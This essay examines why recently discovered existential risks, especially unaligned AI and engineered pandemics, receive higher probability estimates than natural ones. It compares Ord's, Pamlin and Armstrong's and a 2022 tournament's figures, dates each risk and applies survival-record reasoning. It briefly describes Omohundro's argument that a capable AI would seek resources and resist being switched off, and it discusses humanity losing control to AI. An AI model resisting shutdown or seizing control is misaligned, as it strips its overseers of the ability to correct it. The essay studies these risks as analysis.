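# Why recently discovered existential risks appear more probable: technological growth or poor estimation

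## The pattern and the two explanations offered for it

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. Examples include an asteroid impact that leaves no survivors and a worldwide tyranny that never ends, but not a plague that kills half of humanity if civilisation recovers. An existential risk is the chance that a given cause brings about such a catastrophe within a stated period, often the next hundred years. Some of these risks, such as that of an asteroid impact, are natural and exist without human action, while others, such as that of nuclear war, are anthropogenic, meaning that human action or technology creates them.

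Researchers who estimate these risks tend to give the highest probabilities to recently discovered dangers, such as engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and the lowest to asteroids and volcanoes. *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* (Michael Dickens, 2020) offers two possible explanations. One is that technology keeps creating greater dangers. The other is that all the risks are small, and the new ones look large because people estimate them badly. If the first explanation is right, the worst danger of the coming century may be one that nobody has thought of yet. The second would mean that the high probabilities already published are overestimates.

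### Ord's estimates

Dickens started from a list by Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford University. In *The Precipice*, published in March 2020, Ord gave his own estimate of the chance that each cause would bring about an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. The causes appear here from least to most probable.

| Cause | Chance within the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
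| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Environmental damage of other kinds | 1 in 1,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |

An engineered pandemic starts from a germ that people have altered or designed. Unaligned AI is AI whose aims conflict with humanity's. The "other" anthropogenic risks include permanent dystopias and nanotechnology. On these figures, unaligned AI is a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war and a hundred thousand times as dangerous as asteroids and comets. Ord's total of 1 in 6 assumes that humanity will make some effort to protect itself. He would have put the total at 1 in 3 if he had assumed no greater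 effort than today's.

Pandemics don't fit neatly into the division between natural and anthropogenic risks. Plagues are as old as civilisation, yet Ord does not class even naturally arising pandemics as a natural risk. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he explained that human activity may make new outbreaks more likely and that a connected world spreads them further. The danger may therefore have changed over time, unlike the danger from asteroids, although better medicine reduces it.

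In the same interview Ord called the figures subjective, order-of-magnitude estimates, and said he had tried to keep them separate from the scientific numbers in the book. For supervolcanic eruptions, for example, geological evidence gives a chance of about 1 in 200 per century. In the supervolcano row, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, which implies that only about one such eruption in fifty would be bad enough to cause one. That factor of fifty is a judgement, though humanity's survival of past eruptions gives it some support.

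The AI figure consists of judgement almost all the way down. Ord described it as the product of two guesses: a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. For the first he leaned on what he took to be the typical view among AI researchers. The second had no record of similar cases behind it. (Losing control need not mean extinction, and Ord did not claim that it would.)

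Ord allowed that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. His error bars, the range within which he thinks the true value lies, therefore run from about 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 300 for nuclear war. Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, found this range surprisingly narrow. Estimates for asteroids can at least draw on relevant data and fairly well-established models, but Aird suspected that for other risks an estimator might be unsure of the order of magnitude even after a decade of thought. Aird also pointed out that the highest estimates can be too high by a larger factor than they can be too low. A risk that Ord puts at 1 in 10 could easily be a hundred times smaller, but it cannot be a hundred times greater because no probability exceeds 1.

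An older list ranks the risks in much the same order but gives generally lower probabilities, which suggests that the ranking is much more robust than the numbers. *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015), by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, puts asteroids at 0.00013%, nuclear war at 0.005% and synthetic biology at 0.01%, according to figures collected by Dickens. It gives only a range for AI, from 0 to 10%, because AI was the risk about which least was known. Its asteroid figure is close to Ord's, but its figure for synthetic biology is more than 300 times lower than Ord's for engineered pandemics, which is roughly the same danger. The disagreement is not limited to new technologies, since the two lists also differ by a factor of about 300 on supervolcanoes.

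The ranking and the dispute over the numbers both persist. In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord judged that since *The Precipice* the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, while the news on pandemics and AI was mixed. None of his figures had changed much. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports incompatible estimates of the risk from AI. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. A panel of automated forecasters puts the chance that AI kills about a billion people by 2050 at under 5%, and its figure for human extinction cannot be higher, since extinction would also involve a billion deaths. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

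### The scientists of 1930

In his book, Ord also imagines asking the scientific establishment of 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years. The scientists would have missed most of the risks in his table, especially the anthropogenic ones, because nuclear fission, genetic engineering and the computer had yet to be discovered or invented. Ord made a similar argument to Wiblin and colleagues in defence of his 1 in 30 estimate for unforeseen dangers. He said that people 50 or 100 years ago would have found it very hard to name what now look like the greatest risks, and that the few who tried did not do well.

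The thought experiment is a strong argument that any list of risks is incomplete, but a weaker argument that the missing risks are the dangerous ones. The second claim also requires that the risks unknown in 1930 really are large, and the evidence for that is the table itself. Someone who suspects that the newest figures are inflated can therefore accept the thought experiment and still doubt the second claim.

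### Dickens's argument

Dickens's July 2020 essay is mainly about risks that nobody has discovered yet. Its argument starts from a pattern in Ord's table, where the more recently people discovered a risk, the more probable it appears. Natural risks, which have been present throughout civilisation's history, pose little threat. Risks that emerged in the twentieth century look more probable, and the most probable come from technologies that did not yet exist when Dickens wrote.

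Dickens favored the growth explanation, that newer risks appear more probable because technology has made them more probable. If so, there is no obvious reason for the trend to stop at AI. Future technologies may bring dangers worse than any on the list, and adding up only the known risks will give too low a total. Dickens acknowledged that better technology can also reduce risk, but extending the historical trend gives little comfort. Dickens claimed no more than 50% confidence in the core argument.

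Dickens allowed for a second kind of unknown risk, one that is already possible but that nobody has noticed. Nuclear weapons, for example, existed from 1945, but scientists did not realise until the early 1980s that a nuclear war could cause a nuclear winter, in which particles high in the atmosphere cool and darken the planet. Aird, in a comment beneath Dickens's essay, noted that before anyone had thought of nuclear winter, people feared that nuclear war would end humanity in other ways, which turned out not to deserve much concern. Aird thought this history, in which people overlooked one danger and overrated others, was weak evidence either way, which seems right for a single case.

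The rival explanation appears in the essay as one of four reasons why unknown risks might matter less than Dickens had suggested. It distinguishes a prior, the probability someone gives to a claim before considering the evidence in question, from a posterior, the probability they give it afterward. A person who knows only how violent asteroid impacts are might start with a prior of 1 in 100 that one ends humanity this century. After learning how long humanity has survived under the same asteroid risk, that person would have a far lower posterior.

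The example follows a remark Ord made to Wiblin and colleagues. He said that asteroids at first seem a very plausible way for humanity to go extinct, but that the estimate drops once one considers that humanity has lasted 2,000 centuries without such an impact. There is no similar way to lower a first estimate of the anthropogenic risks. Ord noted that this does not show those risks are high, and that showing they are requires separate arguments.

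Dickens developed the remark into the estimation explanation, which holds that newer risks appear more probable because poor priors and wide error bars inflate their estimates. People may habitually overestimate any danger they understand poorly, then lower their estimates as they learn more. Estimates for asteroids have gone through that process, but those for AI have not. Dickens noted that the estimate for asteroids might be far higher today if humanity knew much less about the history of impacts. In its full form, this explanation implies that every existential risk is unlikely, so worrying much about the known risks, let alone the unknown ones, would be a mistake.

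Ord conceded part of this. Arden Koehler, one of his interviewers, asked whether his figures for AI and engineered pandemics were high because these risks lack precedent. He agreed that there was "a strong connection", mainly because precedent supplies the data that can confirm a low rate. He added that a little new evidence could change the high estimates for uncertain risks more than any others.

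Dickens nevertheless found the estimation explanation unpersuasive, for two reasons. The first was a reply to an argument by the philosopher Will MacAskill, which Dickens linked with the estimation explanation. MacAskill held that one should assume a low base rate of existential catastrophe unless there is good reason to think the present is very different from the past. Dickens replied that it is very different because civilisation has unprecedented technology and global connections, which make most of human history a poor guide to its prospects.

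The second reason is that some catastrophes have nearly happened. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war more than once. One of these episodes was the Petrov incident of 1983, in which a Soviet officer judged a warning of incoming missiles to be a false alarm. Dickens thought it plausible that the incident had about an 80% chance of ending in war. A nuclear war would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, but it would make one much more likely.

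These replies achieve less than Dickens wanted. The first is a good answer to anyone who infers from a safe past that the present must be safe. It does not answer the suspicion that people overestimate what they have never seen. If anything, it strengthens that suspicion, because an estimator who cannot use history has one less check on a first impression. The second reply rests on real events, even if the 80% is a guess, but those events concern nuclear war, which Ord puts at 1 in 1,000. The pattern depends on the figures of 1 in 30 and 1 in 10 further down his table, and the near misses of the Cold War are little help in judging those.

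### How the two explanations fit together

The growth explanation concerns the dangers themselves, while the estimation explanation concerns the people who estimate them. Ord made a similar distinction in 2024, when he gave two reasons for lowering his estimate of the risk from climate change. Humanity had reduced the risk by cutting its emissions below the path that once seemed likely. Scientists had also found that a given amount of carbon dioxide was less likely to cause extreme warming than previously thought, which showed that the risk had been smaller all along.

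Since the claims have different subjects, both can be true. Any published figure can be treated as the true risk multiplied by an error factor, which is 1 if the figure is correct and 10 if it is ten times too high. Ord's figure for AI is 100 times his figure for nuclear war. If, for illustration, the nuclear figure is correct and the AI figure is ten times too high, then AI is still ten times as dangerous as nuclear war, and each explanation accounts for a factor of ten. Other splits are just as possible. The two accounts exclude each other only in their extreme forms, such as the claim that all existential risks are equally tiny, or that nobody has overestimated any of them.

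A future fall in the estimates would not by itself show which explanation is right. Aird made this point in another comment on Dickens's essay, after granting that both explanations were plausible. If the world developed advanced AI, nanotechnology and biotechnology and came through several decades unharmed, people in 2070 would have good reason to think such technologies less dangerous than they seemed in 2020. That would not mean the 2020 estimates were foolish, because the people who made them lacked the evidence from those decades.

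## Does the pattern hold once discovery is dated carefully?

Ord suggested to Wiblin and colleagues that somebody should plot the known risks by date of discovery, to see whether humanity is running out of new ones. Dating the risks is difficult because "discovery" can mean different things. People may notice a danger decades before anyone finds a credible way for it to cause a global catastrophe. The cause may be older than humanity or may not exist yet.

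### Three dates for each risk

Before any nuclear bomb existed, the physicist Edward Teller made rough calculations suggesting that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end human life. Pamlin and Armstrong recount that a later study, LA-602, concluded he was wrong. The first nuclear weapons were built in 1945, but the idea of nuclear winter, now the most credible way for a nuclear war to cause a global catastrophe, dates only from 1982–83.

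Asteroids existed billions of years before people discovered the risk they pose. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids make impact craters, and that volcanic activity was a serious rival explanation until then. The theory that an impact killed the dinosaurs dates from 1980. Ord also called supervolcanoes a very recent discovery. By contrast, scientists were already seriously discussing artificial intelligence and its risks in the 1950s, according to a note in Ord's book that Dickens quotes. If these dates are right, people recognized the danger from AI before scientists had confirmed that asteroids make craters.

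The table below gives three dates for each of eight risks on Ord's list. It omits his entries for unforeseen risks, other anthropogenic risks and other environmental damage because each covers a collection of risks with no single date. The numbers in brackets rank the dates from earliest to latest, and tied dates share the average of their ranks.

| Cause | Rank by Ord's probability (1 = lowest) | Danger noticed | Credible mechanism found | Cause possible |
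|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 | 1950s (3.5) | 1974 (3) | Before humanity (2) |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 2 | 1960 (5.5) | 1980 (4) | Before humanity (2) |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 3.5 | About 1990 (8) | About 1990 (6) | Before humanity (2) |
| "Naturally" arising pandemic | 3.5 | Antiquity (1) | 19th century (1) | Early civilisation (4) |
| Climate change | 5.5 | 1960s (5.5) | 1896 (2) | Industrial era (5) |
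| Nuclear war | 5.5 | Early 1940s (2) | 1982–83 (5) | 1945 (6) |
| Engineered pandemic | 7 | 1970s (7) | 2012 (8) | After 2020 (7.5) |
| Unaligned AI | 8 | 1950s (3.5) | 2008 (7) | After 2020 (7.5) |

Several of these dates are judgement calls. Climate change could go under 1896, when a scientist first raised the possibility of man-made warming, or under the 1980s, when the risk became widely recognised. The table dates stellar explosions from the idea that they could damage the ozone layer, and natural pandemics from the germ theory of disease. For engineered pandemics it uses an experiment that made a bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. For AI it uses Steve Omohundro's argument that a capable AI would seek resources and resist being switched off, whatever its goal. Engineered pandemics and AI have "after 2020" in the last column because Ord, speaking in 2020, did not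 think either catastrophe could happen within a year.

A mechanism that could credibly cause a disaster may also be insufficient to cause extinction. In his research review *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) knew of no credible work showing how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction.

### How well each date predicts Ord's estimates

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The calculation uses each risk's rank by probability and its rank by date. Subtracting the average rank of 4.5 from both and multiplying the results gives 3.5 × 3 = 10.5 for AI, using the date at which the cause became possible. The products for all eight risks add up to 38. The squared differences from the average add up to 41 for one ranking and 39.5 for the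 other. Dividing 38 by the square root of 41 × 39.5, which is 40.2, gives a correlation of 0.94.

The same calculation gives 0.58 for the date of a credible mechanism and only 0.05 for the date when people noticed the danger. Ord's estimates therefore follow the age of the cause closely, but on these dates they are almost unrelated to when people became aware of it. The main reason is that asteroids and supervolcanoes are recent discoveries with low estimates.

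However, the correlation of 0.05 is sensitive to the choice of dates. The discovery of AI risk could reasonably be dated to the 2000s, when more than a handful of people began to study it, and that change alone raises the correlation to 0.48. If, in addition, impact risk is dated to the seventeenth century, when astronomers began to speculate about comets striking the Earth, the correlation rises to 0.58. Leaving AI in the 1950s and moving asteroids to 1980 instead gives −0.11. The correlation based on mechanism dates is no more robust. It is 0.89 for the six risks that remain without pandemics and climate change, for which the mechanisms in the table explain harm better than extinction.

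The correlation with the age of the cause is more robust. It stays above 0.9 if natural pandemics are counted as older than humanity, or if engineered pandemics are dated to the germ-warfare programmes of the Second World War. With only eight risks, a correlation of at least 0.74 in either direction would arise by chance about one time in twenty, so 0.94 is unlikely to be luck, but 0.58 could easily be.

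Even so, the age of the cause does not explain all the variation in Ord's estimates. Stellar explosions, asteroids and supervolcanoes have the same rank by age, yet his estimates for them differ by a factor of 100,000. Part of the correlation also arises because he used humanity's long survival to limit his estimates for natural risks. All eight estimates come from one person, so they are not independent.

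Dickens's pattern therefore needs rewording. Ord's estimates are highest for causes that became possible recently or are not yet possible, and the date of discovery matters much less. This counts against the crudest form of the estimation explanation, in which any newly noticed danger looks alarming because it is new. If that were right, asteroids and supervolcanoes would have high estimates too. The reworded pattern is still compatible with the form Dickens described, in which people overestimate risks they understand poorly, because ancient causes leave craters and ash that can teach scientists a great deal soon after they notice the danger. The growth explanation predicts the reworded pattern as well.

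### Natural or technological, early or late

Sorting the risks by type as well as by date helps separate how long a cause has existed from how recently people recognised the risk. The table below adds gamma-ray bursts, ozone depletion and particle colliders, which Ord does not list separately. All the figures are Ord's except the one for colliders.

| | Noticed before 1960 | Noticed in 1960 or later |
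|---|---|---|
| **Natural** | "Naturally" arising pandemic (1 in 10,000); supernova (part of Ord's 1 in 1,000,000,000 for stellar explosions) | Asteroid or comet impact (1 in 1,000,000); supervolcanic eruption (1 in 10,000); gamma-ray burst (also part of the figure for stellar explosions) |
| **Technological** | Nuclear war (1 in 1,000); unaligned AI (1 in 10) | Climate change (1 in 1,000); engineered pandemic (1 in 30); ozone depletion (no estimate); particle colliders (1 in 50,000,000 to 1 in 100,000) |

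Each of Ord's figures in the technological row is at least ten times any figure in the natural row. There is no such difference between the early and late columns.

Gamma-ray bursts are an example of a late discovery that caused little alarm. American satellites built to watch for nuclear tests detected these intense flashes of radiation during the Cold War, and astronomers traced them to other galaxies. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, a supernova or gamma-ray burst close enough to badly deplete the ozone layer happens once every 250 to 500 million years, a chance of between 1 in 2.5 million and 1 in 5 million per century. Ord's figure is hundreds of times lower. He doubted that the extra ultraviolet light would cause human extinction, since people can stay indoors, and noted that no nearby star seems close to exploding.

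Colliders are the exception in the technological row because the danger was noticed recently but its estimated probability is low. Physicists have considered whether a particle collider could create a black hole, or a strange form of matter that converts everything it touches. Published estimates of the chance of catastrophe from one American collider, the RHIC, ranged from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in 50 million. One reason for reassurance is that cosmic rays collide at far higher energies all the time without destroying anything. Both explanations are consistent with this case. The estimates may be low because the natural record corrected people's first impressions, or because colliders add no danger that nature had not already produced.

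Lists of current risks have little reason to include technological dangers that governments have largely dealt with, such as ozone depletion. Manufacturers began using the chemicals responsible around 1930, chemists warned about them in 1974, and researchers reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985. Governments agreed to cut production two years later. The philosopher John Leslie, whom a commenter on Dickens's essay quotes, used the ozone hole as his example of a nasty surprise from technology, but ozone depletion has no entry of its own in Ord's table. If solved problems drop out in this way, the technological dangers that remain will look worse than a typical one.

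The cells contain too few risks for their averages to be meaningful. The cell for natural risks discovered early contains two, and one of them is pandemics, which Ord did not class as natural. The cell for technological risks discovered early contains nuclear war and AI, so moving AI to the later column would leave only nuclear war.

### Pamlin and Armstrong's list

Ord is one estimator, so it matters whether other people's lists show the same pattern. Pamlin and Armstrong's 2015 list gives two probabilities for most risks. The first is for an "infinite impact", which is the end of all human life, or a collapse of civilisation into great suffering from which it never recovers. The second is for the "infinite threshold", a lesser disaster that could set off a chain of events leading to an infinite impact. The figures, from their full report, cover the next 100 years, except for climate change,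 where they cover 200.

| Cause | Infinite threshold | Infinite impact |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano | 0.002% | 0.00003% |
| Global pandemic | 5% | 0.0001% |
| Major asteroid impact | 0.01% | 0.00013% |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.005% |
| Extreme climate change | 5% | 0.01% |
| Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Unknown consequences | 5% | 0.1% |
| Artificial intelligence | 0–10% | 0–10% |

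They also put the chance of an ecological catastrophe that crosses the threshold at 0.5%, but found no estimate of its infinite impact. They gave no figures for a collapse of the global system or for bad global governance.

The right-hand column broadly matches Ord's pattern. Natural causes and pandemics are at the bottom, nuclear war and climate change are higher, and synthetic biology and nanotechnology are at least as high as those two. AI could belong at either end because its range starts at zero.

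The threshold column looks quite different, with nuclear war and climate change, at 5%, several times as probable as disasters from synthetic biology or nanotechnology. Much of the pattern therefore comes from the step between the two columns, a judgement about how often a terrible disaster becomes permanent. Dividing one column by the other puts that chance at 1 in 50,000 for pandemics, 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, 1 in 100 for synthetic biology and 100% for AI. Pamlin and Armstrong give reasons for the two extremes. A pandemic leaves buildings, machines and ecosystems intact, which helps survivors recover, while most experts they drew on assumed that an AI capable of causing a disaster above the threshold could also cause a permanent one. These arguments are sensible, but the ratios can't be checked because nobody has observed a disaster of this kind become permanent for any of these risks.

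### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It brought together specialists and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate short-range predictions (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that about 170 people, split roughly evenly between the two groups, answered 59 questions. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their answers with others from their own group. Later stages mixed specialists with superforecasters and encouraged them to persuade each other.

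Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so for questions about dates after 2030, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say. They also gave prizes for good written arguments. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, give these medians for the superforecasters.

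| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Non-anthropogenic causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| All causes | 9.05% | 1% |

The pathogen figures come from a separate survey after the tournament, because funders worried that open discussion might spread dangerous information. That makes them less comparable with the rest.

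AI again ranks as the most likely cause of extinction, and natural causes as the least likely. Engineered pathogens break the pattern, since the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about seven times as likely as they were to cause extinction. The pattern is weaker still for catastrophe, where nuclear weapons rank well ahead of AI, and natural pathogens slightly ahead of engineered ones. As in Pamlin and Armstrong's figures, the newest technologies stand out much more as causes of extinction than as causes of mass death.

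The specialists gave higher numbers. The median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and of extinction from AI at 3%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction across all causes. A comment beneath that announcement puts the experts' median for extinction by nuclear war at 0.55%. The experts' estimates of extinction from AI and from nuclear war are each seven or eight times the superforecasters', but both groups consider AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction.

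Hadshar writes that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between risks. That is roughly true of the ratio between nuclear war and natural risks, but Ord rates AI 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war. The two sets of estimates are within a factor of three of each other on nuclear war and on natural risks as a whole, but differ by a factor of 26 on AI and about 330 on engineered pandemics. Ord and the superforecasters both rank AI highest, but they disagree widely about how much more probable the recently discovered risks are than the older ones.

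### How independent the lists are

A fourth list comes from a 2008 survey of experts by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. The Wikipedia article *Global catastrophic risk* gives the survey's estimates of the chance of human extinction before 2100. Nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI each got 5%, engineered pandemics 2%, nuclear war 1% and natural pandemics 0.05%. Nuclear terrorism is the exception, because it is a newer danger than nuclear war but got only 0.03%.

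The four lists have similar slopes, but they overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent lists would provide. Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute when he co-wrote the 2015 report. The report lists Ord and Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 survey, as contributors. Pamlin and Armstrong also collected existing estimates instead of making new ones, and warned that the only AI figures came from a small group that included many AI enthusiasts.

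The tournament is more independent, though not fully so. Its organisers advertised for participants in *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, a post on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long been interested in existential risk. According to a comment beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The superforecasters' medians are therefore the best outside check on Ord's ranking. But participants were rewarded for guessing other people's answers, which gave everyone a reason to pay attention to prevailing opinion, and *The Precipice* had been in print for two years.

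The lists also measure different things. Pamlin and Armstrong's infinite impact is close to an existential catastrophe as Ord defines it, while the 2008 survey and the tournament asked about extinction. The broader category raises estimates more for new technologies, because it adds outcomes such as a permanent loss of control to AI's total, while there are few ways an asteroid could ruin humanity's future without killing nearly everyone. This could explain some of the gap between Ord's 10% for AI and the superforecasters' 0.38%. It cannot explain why AI ranks first, because the superforecasters ranked it first for extinction alone.

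## What a long survival record shows, and why new technologies lack one

Ord's risk estimates are lowest for the dangers humanity has lived with longest. One reason is that a long record of surviving a danger limits how large that danger can be, and new technologies have no such record.

### How survival limits a constant risk

Suppose a cause has the same chance r of destroying humanity every year. The chance of surviving one year is 1 − r, so the chance of surviving T years is (1 − r)^T, which is about e^(−rT) when r is small (e is about 2.718). Ord gave Wiblin and colleagues the example of a 1% risk per century, or about 1 in 10,000 a year. Over the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed, rT comes to 20, so the chance of survival is e^(−20), about 1 in 500 million. Either humanity has been extremely lucky or the natural risk is well below 1% per century.

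Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this argument to set numerical upper limits on the natural extinction rate. They calculated how probable humanity's survival would be at each annual rate, and compared that with how probable it would be at a baseline rate of 1 in 100 million. They considered a rate unlikely if it made survival ten times less probable than the baseline did, and all but impossible if a million times less probable. The limits also depend on which ancestors count as human.

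| Start of the record | Length in years | Annual risk probably below | Annual risk almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern human fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

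The limits cover all natural causes together, including undiscovered ones that a list of separate hazards would miss. They are upper limits, so the true risk may be far lower. They also depend on a prior, so someone who began almost certain that the rate was high could still believe it after seeing the survival record.

An annual risk of 1 in 87,000 is about 1 in 870 over a century, and an annual risk of 1 in 870,000 is about 1 in 8,700. The lower figure is close to Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks combined. Both are far higher than his 1 in 1,000,000 for asteroids and comets, which requires evidence about the objects themselves, such as craters and telescope surveys. Survival alone can explain why natural risks are near the bottom of his table, but not why some of his estimates are so low.

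The argument also requires that the danger has not increased. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), a podcast interview about his book, Ord added that a risk may go up and down, provided nobody has reason to think it is higher now. Pandemics do not meet this condition. Ord pointed out in Clearer Thinking's *How can we save the world?* (2021), another podcast interview, that until ships crossed the Atlantic, humanity lived in separate populations, so no single outbreak could reach everyone. The survival record is still of some use in judging estimates of pandemic risk. According to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, anyone who puts the annual chance of extinction from a natural disease above 1 in 1,000 must believe that modern conditions have multiplied the danger by at least 14, and perhaps by more than 870.

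### The same reasoning applied to a new technology

Turning a survival record into a probability requires a prior. The simplest is a uniform prior, which treats every annual risk from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. It leads to Laplace's rule of succession. After n safe years, the chance that the next year is also safe is (n + 1)/(n + 2).

The chance of going the next m years without a catastrophe is the product of the chances for each year: (n + 1)/(n + 2), (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on up to (n + m)/(n + m + 1). Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one catastrophe in those m years is therefore m/(n + m + 1).

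For the next 100 years, this formula gives 100/200,101, or about 0.05%, for a danger that humanity has survived for 200,000 years. For nuclear weapons, which humanity has survived for 81 years (1945 to 2026), it gives 100/182, or 55%. For a technology invented today, it gives 100/101, or 99%. The newest danger appears almost 2,000 times as probable as the oldest, although the calculation uses no information about either danger except its age.

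The two high figures are not credible. Ord's estimate for nuclear war is 0.1%, and the 55% figure is much higher mainly because a uniform prior starts from an average risk of 50% a year. Other priors give different results for the next 100 years.

| Prior | After 200,000 safe years | After 81 safe years | No record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on the risk per year | 0.05% | 55% | 99% |
| Uniform on the risk per century | 0.05% | 36% | 50% |
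| Half on "it can never happen", half uniform on the risk per year | 0.00000025% | 0.7% | 50% |
| Uniform, plus 1,000 imaginary safe years | 0.05% | 8.5% | 9.1% |
| Uniform, plus 100,000 imaginary safe years | 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The difference between the top two rows comes only from the choice of time unit. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, illustrated the problem with two seismologists who have seen no earthquake for a decade. One counts the decade as a single trial and gets a 2/3 chance that the next decade will be quiet, while the other counts ten yearly trials and gets 11/21. For events that have not yet happened, Sevilla and Erdil recommend a formula that doesn't depend on the unit. After T years without an event, the chance of a first one in the next t years is t/(T + t). This formula gives almost the same answers as the top row for the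 two older dangers, but makes catastrophe certain for a technology with no record. Sevilla and Erdil warn that it performs badly when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

The third row uses a kind of prior that the biologist J. B. S. Haldane studied in 1932. It gives some weight to the possibility that an event never happens. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) explains that this makes the event's probability fall with the square of the length of the record. Such a prior is easier to defend for an untested technology, which may turn out to be incapable of destroying humanity, than for asteroids, because one probably killed the dinosaurs.

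The bottom two rows represent people who start out fairly confident that each danger is small. With 1,000 imaginary safe years, nuclear weapons and a brand-new technology get nearly the same figure, because 81 real years barely change the person's initial belief. With 100,000 imaginary years, the newest danger is only three times as probable as the oldest. The estimates fall steeply with a danger's age only for people who initially take high annual risks seriously.

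Relying on age alone can also give silly answers. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes that Laplace's rule gives a ten-year-old child an 11/12 chance of living another year and an 80-year-old man an 81/82 chance, although he is nearer to death. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* similarly criticizes a rule equivalent to Sevilla and Erdil's formula. At the end of November 1999, the musical *Cats* had run for 6,263 days, so the rule gave it a one in five chance of running for at least another 68.6 years. The paper recommends including whatever is known about the relevant timescales in the prior.

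Uniform priors give even worse results when applied to a whole list of threats. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) assigns a uniform prior to the fraction of civilisations that survive each of N independent threats. Before any evidence, the average chance of surviving each threat is one half, and the chance of surviving them all is 1 in 2^N. Ord's list has eleven threats, which would make the chance 1 in 2,048. Splitting one threat into two would halve the chance again, although the world would be no more dangerous.

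### What 81 safe years can rule out

The method of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues does not require a particular prior, so it is a fairer test of how much a short record can establish. When it is applied to nuclear weapons, an annual risk of existential catastrophe counts as unlikely only above about 2.8%, a rate that would make a catastrophe within a century 94% probable. The record is therefore consistent with almost every serious estimate. The chance of 81 safe years would be about 92% if the true risk were 1 in 10 per century and 99.9% if it were 1 in 1,000, so the safe years are only weak evidence for the lower estimate over the higher one.

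A short survival record is consistent with a high risk but, as Ord acknowledged, is not evidence of one. Every safe year is at least slight evidence that the risk is lower.

People in the first decades of a technology would probably see no catastrophe under either explanation for the pattern. Too little time would have passed for a large danger to show, if the growth explanation is right, or to correct a poor first guess about a small danger, if the estimation explanation is right.

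Snyder-Beattie and colleagues nevertheless concluded that anthropogenic risks are probably greater than natural ones. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit on natural risk. But 1962 was an exceptional year. If the risk over all 81 years of nuclear weapons totals 1 in 3,000, it averages about 1 in 243,000 a year, below the limits they drew from the 200,000-year record. The comparison is suggestive, but it depends on a guess about how often nuclear war would cause extinction and on how typical the crisis was.

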